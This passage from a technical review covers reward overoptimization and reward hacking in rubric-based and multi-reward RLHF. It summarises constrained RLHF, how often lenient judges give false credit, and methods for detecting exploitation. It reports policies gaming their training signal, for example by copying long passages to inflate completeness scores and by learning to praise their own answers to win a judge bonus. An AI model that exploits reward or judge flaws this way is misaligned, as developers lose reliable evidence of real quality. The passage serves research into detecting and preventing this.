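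Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which a judge marked a criterion as met and three stronger models all rejected it. In 36.0% of cases, the response met only part of the criterion. In 34.6%, the judge treated something implied as if it were stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or a general match of topic. The most common specific error, at 32.9%, was accepting a response with only one of two required elements. This is a problem for all-or-nothing groups, where the judge must confirm that several requirements are all met.

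### When a reward stops tracking quality

A reward model can be useful at first and become misleading as its score rises. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) believed their paper, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, was the first to study this problem with several reward models. They used two rewards to train GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One, METEOR, measures how closely a reply's wording matches a reference reply. The other measured whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information.

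The researchers first trained policies on each reward alone, without a KL penalty. As the reward increased, a separate evaluation score rose and then fell. They called the reward's value at the peak its proxy point. They then fitted a surface to the results, with the evaluation score as a function of both rewards. The score did not peak where both rewards were at their proxy points, so how far a developer should push one reward depends on the level of the other.

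The same may be true of Wu and colleagues' rewards. Without the relevance reward, their policy copied long passages to raise completeness. A limit on completeness that works alongside a relevance reward might therefore be far too high without one.

The remedy gives each reward a target instead of a fixed weight. The version that performed best solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_k] = \theta_k \text{ for every aspect } k$$

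where $\theta_k$ is the proxy point of reward $k$. The policy stays as close as possible to the starting model while its average rewards reach their targets. During training, each reward has a multiplier $m_k$ between −1 and 1, which rises when the average reward is below its target and falls when it is above. The advantage that PPO uses is

$$A = \Big(K - \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k\Big) A_{\text{KL}} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k A_k$$

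If intent is well below its target and METEOR is slightly above, the multipliers might be 0.8 and −0.2. Training then pushes intent up and METEOR down, and the weight on staying close to the starting model is 2 − (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.4. By contrast, ALaRM's threshold rule adds an aspect reward once the overall score is high enough, but sets no upper limit on the aspect reward.

This method and a variant that set only minimum levels both scored higher than PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers allowed as many preliminary runs for choosing weights as for finding proxy points. The method also held up better when they trained three times as long. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower made results worse, and joint proxy points worked better than separate ones.

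The main obstacle is that finding the targets requires some measure of true quality. Moskovitz and colleagues used an average of other automatic measures, so their results don't show that people would have preferred the replies. They also tested only two rewards and a small model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later used the constrained method as a baseline, with a learned reward model in place of the original measures. Because it used only one reward model, it could not test whether the targets still depend on one another.

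Recent rubric experiments suggest that when quality starts to fall also depends on the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score was still rising at the last checkpoint. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps, so early stopping would have helped only if it came very early in training.

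### Are separate scores easier to check?

Even so, one argument for separate scores is that they make exploitation visible. A developer who sees factuality rise while relevance falls can recognize the trade-off and change the weights, which isn't possible when the only signal is a rising holistic reward.

Mahmoud and colleagues provide the best evidence that checking each criterion separately is useful. Every 25 training steps, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, had newly marked as met. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The separate checks also revealed the kinds of mistake behind the false credit, which a single overall score could not have done.

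But detecting the problem took stronger judges. The training judge's score kept rising until the end, or nearly the end, of every run, while the stronger judges' total score levelled off. That difference was enough to reveal the problem, so the separate scores were more useful for explaining it than for detecting it.

The same study describes a warning sign that needs no judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much less likely the policy would be to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges' score peaked. However, the method doesn't use separate scores. It also probably can't detect what the rubric omits, because it measures how well the policy has learned the rubric.

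Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set up training so that separate scores would reveal exploitation directly. They added a bonus for a known flaw, such as praising one's own answer, to an ordinary rubric reward and recorded the two parts separately, so they could see when the bonus kept rising and the ordinary reward did not. Qwen3-4B exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. The policy that learned to praise itself on medical questions scored 36.1 on HealthBench, against 47.4 for one trained without the bonus. In ordinary training, researchers don't know the judge's flaws in advance, so they can't separately record the reward earned by exploiting them.

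Exploitation can begin at widely different points in training, so a developer has to keep checking throughout. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that exploitation set in late, and that checks during training revealed a decline that scores at the end did not show. Its method leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step so that the policy can't rely on a fixed template. It scores all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, which keeps GRPO's comparisons fair.

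Separate scores can also mislead a developer who tests them in the wrong way. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider a task in which a successful answer must satisfy two conditions, and one model checks only the first. A natural test of that model is how often it scores a successful answer above a failed one, counting ties as half. Suppose the model is perfect, and let $q$ be the share of failed answers that satisfy the first condition but not the second. The model can't tell these from successes, so its score on the test is

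$$1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the first condition was putting the answer in a box and the second was getting it right. Before training, 16% of the failed answers had a box, so a perfect box checker would score 0.92. After training, 96% did, so it would score 0.52, barely better than chance. The actual checker could still detect missing boxes almost perfectly, but its score fell from 0.92 to 0.51 because the policy now rarely left out the box.

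A developer who trusted this test might replace a good checker with a worse one. Using comments labelled for emotion, Cieślak and Łubiński compared a model that detected only annoyance with one that mixed in a signal for gratitude. The mixed model was worse at detecting annoyance (0.570 against 0.679) but scored higher on the overall test (0.681 against 0.442). Retraining a checker on the policy's latest answers can also make it worse, because those answers contain too few of the mistakes it has to recognise.

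Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each reward model on answers that fail its own condition, and keeping those answers in the data for retraining. They don't claim that any existing system tests and replaces its reward models in exactly this way. QA-Feedback's separate labels for relevance and factual errors would allow such a test, but only on T5-large's early answers.
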